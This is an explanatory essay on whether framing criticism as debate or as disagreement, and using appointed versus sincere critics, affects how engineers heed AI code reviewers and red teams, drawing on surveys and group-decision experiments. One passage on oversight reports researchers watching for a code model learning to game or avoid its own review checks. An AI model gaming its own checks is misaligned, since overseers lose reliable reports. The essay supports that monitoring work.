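# How framing disagreement affects whether people heed AI critics and red teams

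## What it means to heed an AI critic or a red team

An AI critic is an AI system that points out faults in a piece of work, a decision or another AI's output. AI critics now comment on program code, research papers and plans. A red team is a group of people, or more recently of AI systems, whose job is to look for ways in which a plan or system fails. Red teams are older than AI critics, and their name comes from war games in which a red side plays the enemy. A finding is one specific fault that a critic or a red team reports to whoever is responsible for the work.

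A correct finding has no effect if the people who could act on it ignore it. Researchers who study teams have found that people respond better to the same opinion when it is framed as a debate rather than a disagreement. It is less clear whether this framing would help people deal with AI critics, because the main experiments used only human groups.

### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announces a tool in which several AI agents read each proposed change to a program. It describes a one-line change to a running service that looked routine, the kind engineers normally approve quickly. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step in which the service checks who is logging in. The fault was fixed before the change joined the main code, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught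 it alone. Anthropic sells the tool, so it had a reason to choose an example that ended well.

The AI critic was right, but the service could still have broken for several reasons. The engineer might have scrolled past the comment, or read it without seeing how one line could lock everybody out. They might have understood it but dismissed it as another false alarm. Or they might have agreed and planned to fix the problem later, but merged the change anyway.

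Heeding a critique means weighing it and changing a decision or a piece of work because of it. People first have to notice the critique and understand it, and if any of these steps fails, the critique is wasted.

Developers' own accounts suggest that outright neglect of AI code review is rare. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of the roughly 1,200 who answered a question about AI comments on the code changes they review, 89% had checked whether such comments were valid, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and 47% had followed up with the person who wrote the code. Only 4% mostly ignored the comments. But these figures don't show how often reviewers did each thing, and someone who checks one comment in twenty still counts as having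 checked. They also describe reviewers, who are often not the ones who have to change the code. In the same survey, 45% of respondents said that code authors failed to engage with AI comments about half the time or more.

Framing, meaning how and where a critic presents a finding, could plausibly matter at every step.

Whether people notice a finding depends a good deal on the comments that came before it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that early versions of a review bot were so noisy that people would now ignore it. A valid finding is also likely to be overlooked if it follows ten quibbles, which is presumably why Anthropic's tool ranks bugs by severity and opens with a single overview comment.

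Whether people understand a criticism depends on how it is written. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and scored the comments for reading ease from 0 to 100, with higher scores being easier. Human reviewers averaged between 67 and 73, and AI reviewers between 43 and 44. The gap is large, although the score is a crude measure based on the length of words and sentences, and a programmer may follow a dense comment without trouble.

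When people weigh a critique, they compare it with what they already believe, and they often judge the source along with the argument. Another developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described coworkers who see an AI review and conclude that "no human reviewed it". That conclusion gives them a reason to discount a comment before considering what it points out. The contrast between debate and disagreement matters mainly at this step, because it concerns whether people treat an opposing view as something they can answer or something they have to fend off.

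People sometimes agree with a criticism but don't act on it. Zhong and colleagues examined a sample of 383 AI code suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted. In 11.2% of these cases, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change in the code. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way. Those developers heeded the finding, but they would be classified as having refused it if only adopted suggestions were counted.

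Recording what people decide is easier than recording why. In August 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub began letting users give a reason when they resolve, or close, a comment from its Copilot reviewer (GitHub, 2026). Without a reason, resolving a comment can mean that it was right, that it was wrong, or that the user wanted it off the screen.

### Why more heeding is not always better

The sensible goal is warranted heeding, which means acting on critiques that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Because critics are sometimes wrong, choosing whatever wording produces the most heeding would be a mistake.

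People can rely on a critic too little or too much. Under-reliance is setting aside a critic that is right, which can result from a break at any step in the chain. Over-reliance is trusting a critic more than it deserves, most plainly by acting on a wrong finding, usually because nobody weighed it. One developer in the study by Newman and colleagues described AI comments that look sensible on the surface but make no sense on inspection, so people change the code to match and introduce new problems. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judged code by its readability, its plausibility or the fact that it passed tests, rather than by its correctness. A fluent critique probably gets some of the same undeserved credit.

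People can also over-rely on a critic when it finds nothing. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the AI reviewer they built at OpenAI and call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The survey by Newman and colleagues supports this concern. In it, 54% of respondents said the AI comments missed at least one important issue about half the time or more, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI.

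Framing that makes people more willing to accept criticism may do harm as well as good. If a friendlier tone leads a team to fix more real faults but also to change more things that were never broken, the net result depends on how often the critic is right and how much harm each kind of error does. Trębacz and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they tuned their reviewer. They accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a noisy tool.

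Outsiders can rarely tell which critiques were right. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher said that even very experienced software engineers found it hard to judge a review comment on code they did not own or have to maintain. Companies therefore tend to judge a comment by what happened to it. Michael Zhao, writing for Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reported that when its AI reviewer left beta testing in July 2025, developers had resolved 52% of the bugs it reported by the time they merged the code. He took this to show that the rest were false positives.

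That doesn't follow. Some of the other 48% may have been real bugs that people were too busy to fix, and some of the 52% may have been wrong comments that people followed to be agreeable.

A low adoption rate can also be misleading as evidence of bias against AI. Zhong and colleagues found that open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from humans. In their sample of rejected AI suggestions with replies, the most common reason for rejection, at 28.7%, was that the suggestion was incorrect or would break the code. Some of the low adoption is therefore good judgment, but it is hard to say how much because the sample covers only suggestions that received replies. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect, but this number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong findings people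 close without marking them.

### Three things called "debate"

An engineer who rejects an AI critic's finding has a task conflict with it, meaning a difference of opinion about the work rather than a personal clash. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Recipe for Healthy Conflict* gives the example of two employees who disagree over the name of a new product. In a mild version, they share their opinions, listen to each other and rebut where needed. In an intense version, they argue more forcefully, listen less and repeat themselves. The two versions differ only in how the employees argue, not in which names they prefer.

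A difference of opinion can be expressed in a debate frame, as an exchange of arguments that is open to reply, or in a disagreement frame, as opposition to the other person's position. An AI reviewer using a disagreement frame might write that a change is wrong and must not go in. With a debate frame, it might write that the change seems to break authentication, give the reason, and ask whether some other part of the system already handles this. Tsai and Bendersky (2016) drew this distinction in *The Pursuit of Information Sharing* and reported four studies in which people shared more information when others expressed task conflicts as debates.

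People also use the word for a role or procedure in a meeting. A manager may split a team into sides, or appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the favoured option whatever they believe. These procedures are meant to ensure that someone raises an objection. They don't specify its tone, so a devil's advocate can be as blunt as anyone else.

In AI safety research, "debate" usually means an exercise in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Researchers hope that each AI will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can correctly answer a question they could not have settled alone.

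Evidence about one of these practices is not evidence about another, though their shared name makes them easy to confuse. Tsai and Bendersky compared ways of expressing a conflict among members of a group and measured how much information the listeners shared. A trial of a devil's advocate compares groups with and without an appointed objector, and typically looks at the decision they reach. An experiment on staged debate measures how often judges pick the right answer, but a judge, unlike an engineer under review, has no work of their own to defend. Even if two arguing AIs help judges answer hard questions, an engineer could still brush off a single AI comment, however open its wording, because the engineer may be proud or facing a deadline and the judges were not. Conversely, wording that makes colleagues more forthcoming with each other might do nothing for a reader who doesn't believe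 that the software can be open to persuasion.

### Why it matters for overseeing AI

People increasingly depend on AI to find faults that they would miss, including faults in the work of other AI systems. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from early 2026, reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI came to write about 90% of its code changes. The share of changes that got an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

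The human review that remained was also thinner. The share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a word held steady at around half. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse, but they note that such measures miss many kinds of defect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in open-source code for AI research. By June 2026, the rate of human review comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the rest.

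For now, a person usually makes the final decision. Anthropic's tool, for instance, comments on code changes but does not approve them. But if the person reads little of the code and mostly reads the AI's findings, their oversight consists largely of how they handle those findings. They get no benefit from a better critic if they dismiss its correct findings, and accepting every finding leaves the decision to the critic.

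The second possibility needs particular care when the critic and the author are closely related. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model has learned to game or avoid its own checks. They had not seen this happen by late 2025, but they had no clean way to measure it and relied on indirect evidence, such as how often the reviewer found real problems in AI-written code compared with human-written code.

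## Deciding whether to present a conflict as a debate

An engineer who receives a finding from an AI critic often has information the critic lacks. Another service may already check the input, or a customer may have asked for the behaviour that looks like a bug. If the engineer doesn't share this, nobody else can tell whether the finding is right.

Tsai and Bendersky describe a similar problem in groups of people, whose members give too much weight to information everyone already has and too little to what only one of them knows, and so make worse decisions. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) pooled 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that groups that shared more information tended to perform better. Tsai and Bendersky asked whether the way one person expresses disagreement changes how much information the others are willing to share.

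### What the debate frame changes

Tsai and Bendersky call the person who voices a difference of opinion the sender and the person who hears it the receiver. Their explanation depends on perceived receptivity, which is how open the receiver thinks the sender is to opposing views. A sender who debates seems more receptive than one who disagrees, so receivers share more of what they know because they expect the sender to consider it.

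A single survey could not establish that debating leads people to share more information, since friendly teams might simply do more of both. Tsai and Bendersky therefore used a causal-chain design, which tests each link separately. They changed how a sender expressed a conflict to see whether receivers formed a different impression, and they changed the impression to see whether receivers shared more. The four studies measured both what receivers intended to share and what they did share, and the results fitted the explanation.

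Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the experiments, that a team plans to move its database to a new server at the weekend. In a disagreement frame, an AI critic could write, "I disagree with moving the database this weekend. Nobody has tested the backup." In a debate frame, it could write, "Let's debate moving the database this weekend. The case against is that nobody has tested the backup. What is the case for going ahead?" Both versions give the same reason against the move, but the debate version leaves an obvious place for somebody to answer that a colleague tested the backup on Tuesday.

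Tsai and Bendersky measured that kind of answer. Whether receivers adopted the sender's opinion is a separate outcome, because a person can explain their reasons at length without conceding anything.

In an experiment reported by Silicon Canals, Li Li Hwangpo and colleagues had 558 US adults read about climate change education policy and then read a counter-argument. Acknowledging the reader's view made the exchange more pleasant for participants, but it changed their opinions no more than the counter-argument alone did.

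For someone introducing an AI critic, getting engineers to share more information is still useful, perhaps more useful than getting them to agree. An engineer's reply exposes the mistake if the critic is wrong, and writing it may help the engineer notice that they have no good answer if the critic is right. But the team only benefits if somebody reads the reply or the AI can take it into account, which a tool that posts one comment and never checks the thread again cannot do.

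### Direct but not forceful

Debating and disagreeing differ partly in force. Weingart, Behfar and colleagues (2015) developed a theory of this in *The Directness and Oppositional Intensity of Conflict Expression*, which Tsai and Bendersky cite. Directness is how explicitly a person states their opposition. Oppositional intensity is how forcefully they oppose, including how firmly they hold to their position and how far they try to undermine the other side.

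People can be direct without being intense. A reviewer who writes that a function returns the wrong total when the shopping basket is empty states the fault openly without attacking anyone. Another reviewer might never name the fault but keep sending the work back with sarcastic questions, which is indirect and fairly intense.

Whoever writes the instructions for an AI critic can easily reduce both directness and intensity by mistake. "It may be worth thinking about unusual baskets" is gentle, but a hurried reader may not realise that it reports a bug. The theory gives a reason to reduce intensity but keep directness.

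In Kareyst Lin's 2022 account of a seminar at Singapore Management University, Tsai explains that intense conflict does damage because people take forceful opposition as a threat and defend their own opinions. In a milder conflict, people share information that helps them understand each other, which reduces the uncertainty that made the situation threatening.

*Can conflict cultivate collaboration* (Tsai, 2023) reports three studies that tested part of this account in pairs of people, combining experiments with surveys of working adults. Two compared debates with disagreements, and the third compared mild with intense conflict. In all three, people collaborated more when they perceived the conflict as milder, because they thought the other person was more open. Differences in emotion did not explain the result. In the first and third studies, the extra collaboration also led to better performance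 on the task.

This goes further than the 2016 work because it connects the debate frame to how well people did, not only how much they said. It also treats a debate as one example of mild conflict, so telling people to express their differences mildly might work as well as telling them to debate.

Other researchers give emotion a larger role. *The effects of conflict type and conflict expression intensity on conflict management* (2021) combines a field study of student product-development teams with an experiment using written scenarios. Both the information people gained and their negative emotions helped explain how they handled a conflict. The Association for Psychological Science describes related research by Todorova and colleagues on 232 employees of a health-care organisation, in which the information people gained from a task conflict helped explain how they felt about it. Openness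 and emotion may therefore be hard to separate in practice, since learning something useful from an argument is a reason to feel better about it.

In the 2021 research, when others expressed a conflict less intensely, people responded with more problem-solving and compromise, but also with more yielding. Between colleagues, yielding may keep the peace and do little harm. But an engineer who yields to a polite AI comment that is wrong is over-relying on it, and measuring only collaboration wouldn't reveal this.

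### When people debate to win

Lin reports that Tsai advises organisations to present discussions as debates. Jane Risen, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, recommends dialogue instead in Chicago Booth's *An Argument for Less Debate*, a 2024 graduation speech.

Risen and her colleagues define debate as people trying to convince each other and dialogue as people trying to understand each other. In *Dialogue vs. Debate*, Wald, Apalkova and colleagues (2021) gave pairs of participants a hiring decision in which each person, without knowing it, had somewhat different information about the candidates. In this kind of task, called a hidden-profile task, a pair usually has to combine their information to identify the best candidate. The researchers told some pairs to understand each other's opinions, told others to convince each other, and gave a third group no instructions. Pairs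 who aimed to understand each other shared more information and chose better candidates than pairs who aimed to convince each other.

Risen adds that telling people to debate didn't make them more persuasive. If anything, participants changed their opinions more after a dialogue. She calls these findings initial, and Wald's CV from July 2024 still listed the research as in progress, so it deserves less weight than a published series of studies.

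The two lines of research conflict less than their advice suggests, because Tsai and Bendersky compared debating with disagreeing, while Wald and colleagues compared it with trying to understand. Debating may well bring out more information than flatly disagreeing does, and less than trying to understand does. Both findings have much the same explanation, which is that people say more to someone who seems to want to hear it.

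Still, the word "debate" is risky because some readers will think of a considered exchange of reasons and others of a contest with a winner. An AI critic that opens with "Let's debate this" may put the second group on guard before they read its finding. The database example would probably lose little if the AI dropped that opening, gave its reason and asked what it might have missed.

A sense of competition can also change how people interpret a confident tone, which matters because AI critics often write very confidently. Vince Chong's *Reading the room* (2025) describes three studies by Tsai and colleagues with participants in Taiwan, Canada and the United States. When people felt little competition with someone who disagreed with them, they took that person's confidence as a sign of competence and found them more persuasive, but when they felt more competition, they tended to see the same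 confidence as an attempt to dominate. These disagreements were between people. An engineer may not feel in competition with a program, though one who suspects that the company bought it to replace them might.

### Whether an AI can seem open to persuasion

Tsai and Bendersky's explanation requires the listener to believe that the sender might change their mind. People readily judge whether a colleague might, because they have seen that colleague in other arguments. It isn't obvious what they should believe about an AI critic, and experiments with human senders don't settle the question.

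An older set of experiments comes a little closer to this situation, although it did not use AI either and tested a different idea. *Information Sharing within groups*, a doctoral dissertation (Tsai, 2012), examined the effect of people who are visibly ambivalent, meaning they see both sides of an issue and have not decided. These experiments are separate from the four that Tsai and Bendersky published in 2016.

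In the first experiment, 76 adults read online about a plan to invest in diesel fuel in China, which could bring rapid growth but might harm the environment. They then saw the opinions of two other participants, whom the experimenters had invented. For half the adults, both invented participants weighed the arguments equally and were undecided. For the rest, one supported the plan and the other opposed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the adults rated the undecided pair as more open to others' ideas than the divided pair (an average of 5.42 compared with 4.97). They were also more willing to share information with the undecided pair (6.05 compared with 5.62).

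The second experiment measured behaviour in 66 adults, who had five minutes to share recommendations for improving the same plan. Those who had seen two undecided people gave 4.72 recommendations on average, compared with 3.79 for those who had seen the divided pair.

These effects are moderate, but the samples are small and the evidence is weak. The difference in perceived openness was statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Tsai used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction and is easier to pass. The number of recommendations also doesn't measure their quality, and one of those counted was to improve the plan by "emphasizing the pros and downplaying the cons".

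The experiments are useful here because participants saw the undecided people only as text on a screen. Participants had never met them, could not hear their voices and did not know how they had behaved before, but a few written lines were enough to make them seem open. AI critics can easily produce such lines, so wording alone could plausibly have some effect. However, participants had been led to believe that people wrote the text, and someone who knows that it came from software may not draw the same conclusion.

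An AI shouldn't copy the ambivalence itself when it has strong evidence. A critic that has found a way for strangers to read customers' passwords shouldn't present itself as torn. It can state firmly what it observed and say what it couldn't check, such as whether the affected page can ever be reached from outside. Tsai also expected ambivalent members to hinder groups that need to work quickly.

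The harder problem is that an AI can use open-sounding words without any effort. A vendor can add "I may be wrong about this" to every comment with one line of instructions, and engineers who see it every day will stop finding it informative. Wald co-wrote a 2022 article on how costly signals increase perceived honesty. A costly signal is, roughly, one that is hard to fake, and a stock phrase is among the easiest to fake.

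An AI's behaviour would be better evidence than a phrase that good replies can change its findings. Suppose an engineer replies that the network gateway already rejects bad input. If the AI then reads the gateway's code, withdraws the finding and points to the line that settled the matter, everyone on the thread can see that the reply had an effect. The withdrawal is convincing because it is a public admission of error, which a vendor has some reason to avoid. A team could also publish how often replies lead the AI to withdraw a finding, and how often it keeps one and why.

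An AI that withdraws a finding whenever somebody objects would seem receptive but be nearly useless. Engineers would soon learn that any excuse makes a comment go away. They need to see that the AI changes its assessment when given a good reason, but not a bad one. A team could test this before relying on the tool by replying to some of its comments about known bugs with weak excuses, and to some of its false alarms with sound explanations.

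Some tools can't read replies, so an invitation to debate them is misleading, and people who reply once will probably not do so again. The team could instead name a person who reads the replies and can overrule the finding. The reader then only has to believe that this person is open to persuasion, which is much closer to what Tsai and Bendersky studied.

### Before or after people decide

The timing of a conflict may matter as well as how it is expressed. In another part of the dissertation, written with Bendersky, Tsai distinguished conflict while a group is generating ideas from conflict while it is choosing among them. People who are still gathering ideas expect different views and can treat them as information. Once they favour an option, they tend to look for support for it, and an objection threatens the agreement they are trying to reach. Tsai expected them to respond to objections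 by holding back what they know.

To test this, Tsai surveyed 261 MBA students in 50 study groups. In the sixth week of a ten-week course, the students reported how much of each type of conflict their group had and how much information members shared. About three weeks later, teaching assistants who didn't know the hypotheses graded a group assignment.

The two sorts of conflict were linked to opposite results. With the other sort held constant, groups one standard deviation (a measure of how much the groups typically differed from one another) higher on conflict over ideas were 0.50 standard deviations higher on information sharing and 0.45 higher on grades. Groups one standard deviation higher on conflict over decisions were 0.58 lower on sharing and 0.36 lower on grades. When Tsai added information sharing to the analysis of grades, the remaining links between conflict and grades were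 weaker and no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if conflict affected grades mainly through sharing.

This was a survey, so it can't show that the conflicts caused the grades. Students also reported conflict and sharing on the same questionnaire, and someone annoyed with their group that week might have given negative answers about both.

Students also did not always answer the questions as the wording would suggest. Tsai had first given a set of questions to 140 other students and used factor analysis to find which ones they answered in similar ways. One question, meant to measure conflict over decisions, asked whether the team regularly debated opposing views about its final course of action. Students answered it as they answered the questions about ideas, and Tsai dropped it. Another question, from an older and widely used survey, asked whether there were frequent conflicts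 about ideas, but the answers resembled those to the questions about decisions.

In both cases the answers divided according to the wording of the questions rather than the stage of work. Every question that used "debate", "express" or "deliberate" fell into one set, and every question that used "disagree" or "conflict" as its main term, without "debate", fell into the other. So the survey of 50 groups may have measured how students argued at least as much as when they argued. Tsai recognised that how people expressed disagreement might explain the distinction and recommended studying it. Tsai and Bendersky (2013) addressed it the following year in a conference paper, *Distinct effects of debate versus disagreement during task conflict on group processes and performance*.

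The evidence on timing is therefore weaker than it looks from the coefficients, but the idea is still plausible, and it is relevant to where companies usually put AI critics. An AI code reviewer comments on a change that someone has already written and wants to merge. On Tsai's account, this is a poor time to object, because the author has made their choice and is trying to finish. A team could also ask for an AI critique of the design, while several options are still open. That would be sensible even if the psychology is wrong, since changing a plan usually takes less work than rewriting finished code.

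It would make no sense to hold back a serious finding because it came late. Tsai considered whether conflict during a decision might help by stopping a group from agreeing too soon, but thought harm more likely on balance. That judgment concerns conflict in general, though, and a finding that a release will delete customers' files is worth the disruption.

### What the average effect of conflict can tell us

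A manager might reasonably ask whether a team should want more conflict at all, however well expressed. Researchers have tried to answer this by pooling many studies in meta-analyses, which report the correlation between task conflict and team performance. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value here means that teams with more task conflict tend to perform worse.

Estimates of the correlation have changed over time. Yuan, Yin and Sun report in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* that De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of −.23 across 25 samples of teams in 2003, and that de Wit, Greer and Jehn found −.01 across 95 samples in 2012. Yuan and colleagues then combined 211 samples and found −.09.

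On its own, an average correlation of −.09 would mean that differences in task conflict account for less than 1% of the variation in team performance. The range around that average is more informative, and Yuan and colleagues give an 80% credibility interval from −.48 to .30.

A credibility interval describes how much the true correlation differs from one setting to another, after allowing for the noise in individual studies. It is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which describes how precisely researchers have estimated the average. Here, the correlation lies between −.48 (a fairly strong negative relationship) and .30 (a moderate positive one) in about 80% of settings. If the correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in nearly four settings out of ten.

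That makes the average a poor guide for any particular team. UIC Business' *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a summary from Yuan's university, says that task conflict "usually does more harm than good". The data just about support "usually", but they don't establish that conflict causes the harm, because a correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. Failing teams have more to argue about, and many studies measure conflict and performance at the same time.

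Even if conflict somewhat worsened performance on average, that would not settle whether a debate frame helps. The meta-analyses compare teams that report more conflict with teams that report less, whereas the choice of frame is between two ways of expressing the same conflict. Combining the two can hide opposite effects. *Moving beyond relationship and task conflict* (DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty, 2013) draws a related distinction between conflict as a state, meaning the differences that team members perceive, and how members deal with those differences.

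The surveys may also miss much of the mild conflict. Yuan and colleagues included only studies in which team members, rather than outside observers, reported the conflict. Members who calmly debate a plan for an hour may not think of it as conflict. In Tsai's factor analysis, three of the four questions in the standard survey grouped with disagreement and only one with debate, which also suggests that the surveys miss mild conflict. Yuan and colleagues found that the choice of survey, national culture and the kind of performance measured all help explain why results differ between studies.

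These 211 correlations also don't describe the choice facing a team with an AI critic. If the AI stayed quiet about a fault it had found, the team would avoid a conflict but the fault would remain. The team therefore has to decide how the AI should raise the fault. The experiments on how people express disagreement are better evidence for that decision than the correlations are, even though the participants were arguing with other people.

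## Choosing who plays the critic

The experiments on debating and disagreeing begin with somebody who objects, but in many meetings nobody does, because everyone favours the same plan or the person with doubts keeps quiet. The team could appoint someone to object, find someone who really disagrees, or ask an AI for criticism. Researchers have compared appointed human objectors with real ones, and their results raise a problem for AI critics. An AI will argue against almost anything on request, so readers may wonder whether it would have raised its objections unprompted.

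### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 (*How to Make the Best Decisions*, Spirituality & Health, 2018). The devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Management researchers later turned the idea into a procedure for groups.

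Suppose a group at a retailer is considering a second warehouse. In devil's advocacy, half the group draws up the plan and lists its assumptions, such as continued growth in orders. The other half criticizes the plan and the assumptions but doesn't have to propose alternatives. The first half then revises the plan, and the exchange continues until both halves can accept it.

Dialectical inquiry requires a counterplan as well. The second half of the group reverses the original assumptions and plans what the company should do if the reversed ones are true. For example, if it assumes that orders are about to level off, it might propose renting space in busy months. The two halves then debate, agree on which assumptions to keep, and base a final recommendation on them.

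In a consensus discussion there are no halves and no roles. Members talk the case through until they reach a decision everyone can accept.

Cosier, who reviewed the early evidence on dialectical inquiry, suggested that groups might get its benefits from a devil's advocate, who also makes people examine their assumptions but doesn't have to write a counterplan. Skipping the counterplan would save human groups a lot of work. An AI can write one in a minute or so, but people still have to read it.

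### What organised conflict gains and costs

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (1986). Groups analysed a business case, and judges rated their recommendations and the assumptions they identified. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did better on both than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

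Members of the consensus groups, however, reported more satisfaction, were more eager to go on working together and accepted the group's decision more fully. A group could therefore write a better plan in response to criticism but carry it out half-heartedly.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using organised conflict made better use of their members' abilities than consensus groups did, which may explain their better decisions. Their recommendations were also better than their members' individual recommendations were on average.

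The loss of satisfaction may depend on the task. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computer game in which groups run a company, using 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Participants were more satisfied with both forms of organised conflict than with consensus, and they found dialectical inquiry exhilarating, especially the debate. But the researchers divided the groups among four conditions, which left only two groups of managers in each. They also counted higher spending on factories and research as a sign of better long-term planning, although a company can easily overspend on both.

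Other experiments do find a social downside. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy in teams with a hidden-profile task, like the hiring decision that Wald and colleagues used. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more friction and bad feeling between members (affective conflict).

The evidence is less clear on which form of organised conflict works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, studied groups meeting in person and by computer, and found that those using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations.

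Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found a clearer benefit for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. He compared both with the expert approach, in which managers base decisions on analyses and proposals from specialist staff, so his results don't show that a devil's advocate would improve on a good open discussion.

By 2019, researchers had published 52 studies of these techniques. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, found that the experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies in real organisations supported dialectical inquiry. He notes that the case studies involved managers and leaders, but the experiments did not. But a case study usually lacks a matching organisation that made the same decision another way, so I would give more weight to the experiments on which technique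 works and to the case studies on whether busy managers would put up with it.

One older experiment was much like receiving comments from an AI. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people worked on a company's strategy after receiving expert advice, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, either in writing or on videotape. They could not argue back. Fjermestad calls this passive participation and reports that results differ between passive and active studies, so the benefits of arguing in person may not carry over to reading a critique on a screen.

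### Critics who mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that someone appointed to object could be as effective as someone who really disagrees. She describes two experiments on the question in Spirituality & Health.

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages they received were pre-programmed. For some participants, all the others seemed to agree. For the rest, one group member argued for a high award in identical words, either as their own opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

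Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides evenly and had more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts that supported their original position, so the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

People might take a devil's advocate more seriously if they knew the advocate believed the argument. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenters typed objections from a script. In one condition the accomplice simply dissented. In the others she was a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with her assigned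 argument, or knew she agreed with it.

Participants facing the plain dissenter produced more and better solutions than those facing any of the devil's advocates. What the group knew about the advocate's real opinion made no detectable difference. A woman who had been asked to make an argument lost the dissenter's advantage even when the group knew she believed it.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members started out preferring the same option, and in others one member preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how far each group looked for information that supported its favourite. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's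 advocacy did, partly because it made groups less confident.

Each study's design addresses a weakness in the other's. Nemeth and colleagues held the arguments constant, so better arguments from sincere dissenters can't explain their result, but their dissenters were actors following a script. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used people who really disagreed, but those people may have known better arguments for their side than an appointed advocate could invent.

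These findings are consistent with the experiments in which devil's advocacy beat consensus, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. It may also matter a lot that the full version of devil's advocacy requires planners to revise their proposal until the critics accept it, whereas Nemeth's participants could read the objections and carry on as before. Having to answer an objection might make up for some of the advocate's lack of conviction, though these experiments didn't test that.

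### Why an assigned role might weaken an argument

Nemeth's main explanation is that nobody can persuade a person who is playing a part. In an ordinary argument, you might drop your objection if I answer it well. A devil's advocate has to keep objecting whatever I say, so I have little reason to look for a good answer. This explanation is close to Tsai and Bendersky's account of receptivity.

Nemeth also thinks that a sincere dissenter shows courage. Someone who stands alone against a group and puts up with its irritation gives the others some evidence that the objection is serious. An appointed advocate risks much less. A book extract on contrarian teams in *Business Standard* adds that appointed advocates have little to gain from pressing their case, so they often don't. This can't explain Nemeth's results, because her dissenters all followed the same script, but it would make appointed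 advocates even less effective in a real meeting.

Defenders of the role reply that it at least gets objections into the open. Clearer Moves' *Structured Dissent*, an anonymous guide and therefore weak evidence, argues that people hide their doubts to protect their standing, and that an assigned role removes that risk because everyone expects the advocate to object. Varol (2018) disputes this, reporting that groups liked devil's advocates and authentic dissenters about equally. I don't think that settles the question, because we can infer little about whether a junior employee dares to contradict a department head from how much strangers like each other after an hour in a laboratory.

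This defence mostly doesn't apply to an AI critic, which has no promotion to lose and so doesn't need a role to protect it. The role could still protect the people around it. An employee who has doubts about the warehouse can say, "I asked the AI for the case against, and this point worried me," which is easier than saying that the boss is wrong. But the employee should then make clear that they share the objection, because a colleague who does is probably the closest the group will get to a sincere dissenter.

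An AI critic also can't show courage, because it risks nothing by objecting. Even if it sounds completely sincere, it may lack part of what made Nemeth's dissenters effective.

### Real opponents often stay opposed

Authentic dissent made people think more broadly in Nemeth's experiments, but that is different from changing their minds. Researchers have learned about the difference from adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree run a study together. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the opponents identify exactly where they differ, agree on what evidence would settle the question, gather that evidence together and publish the result whoever it favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method out of frustration with opponents who talked past each other.

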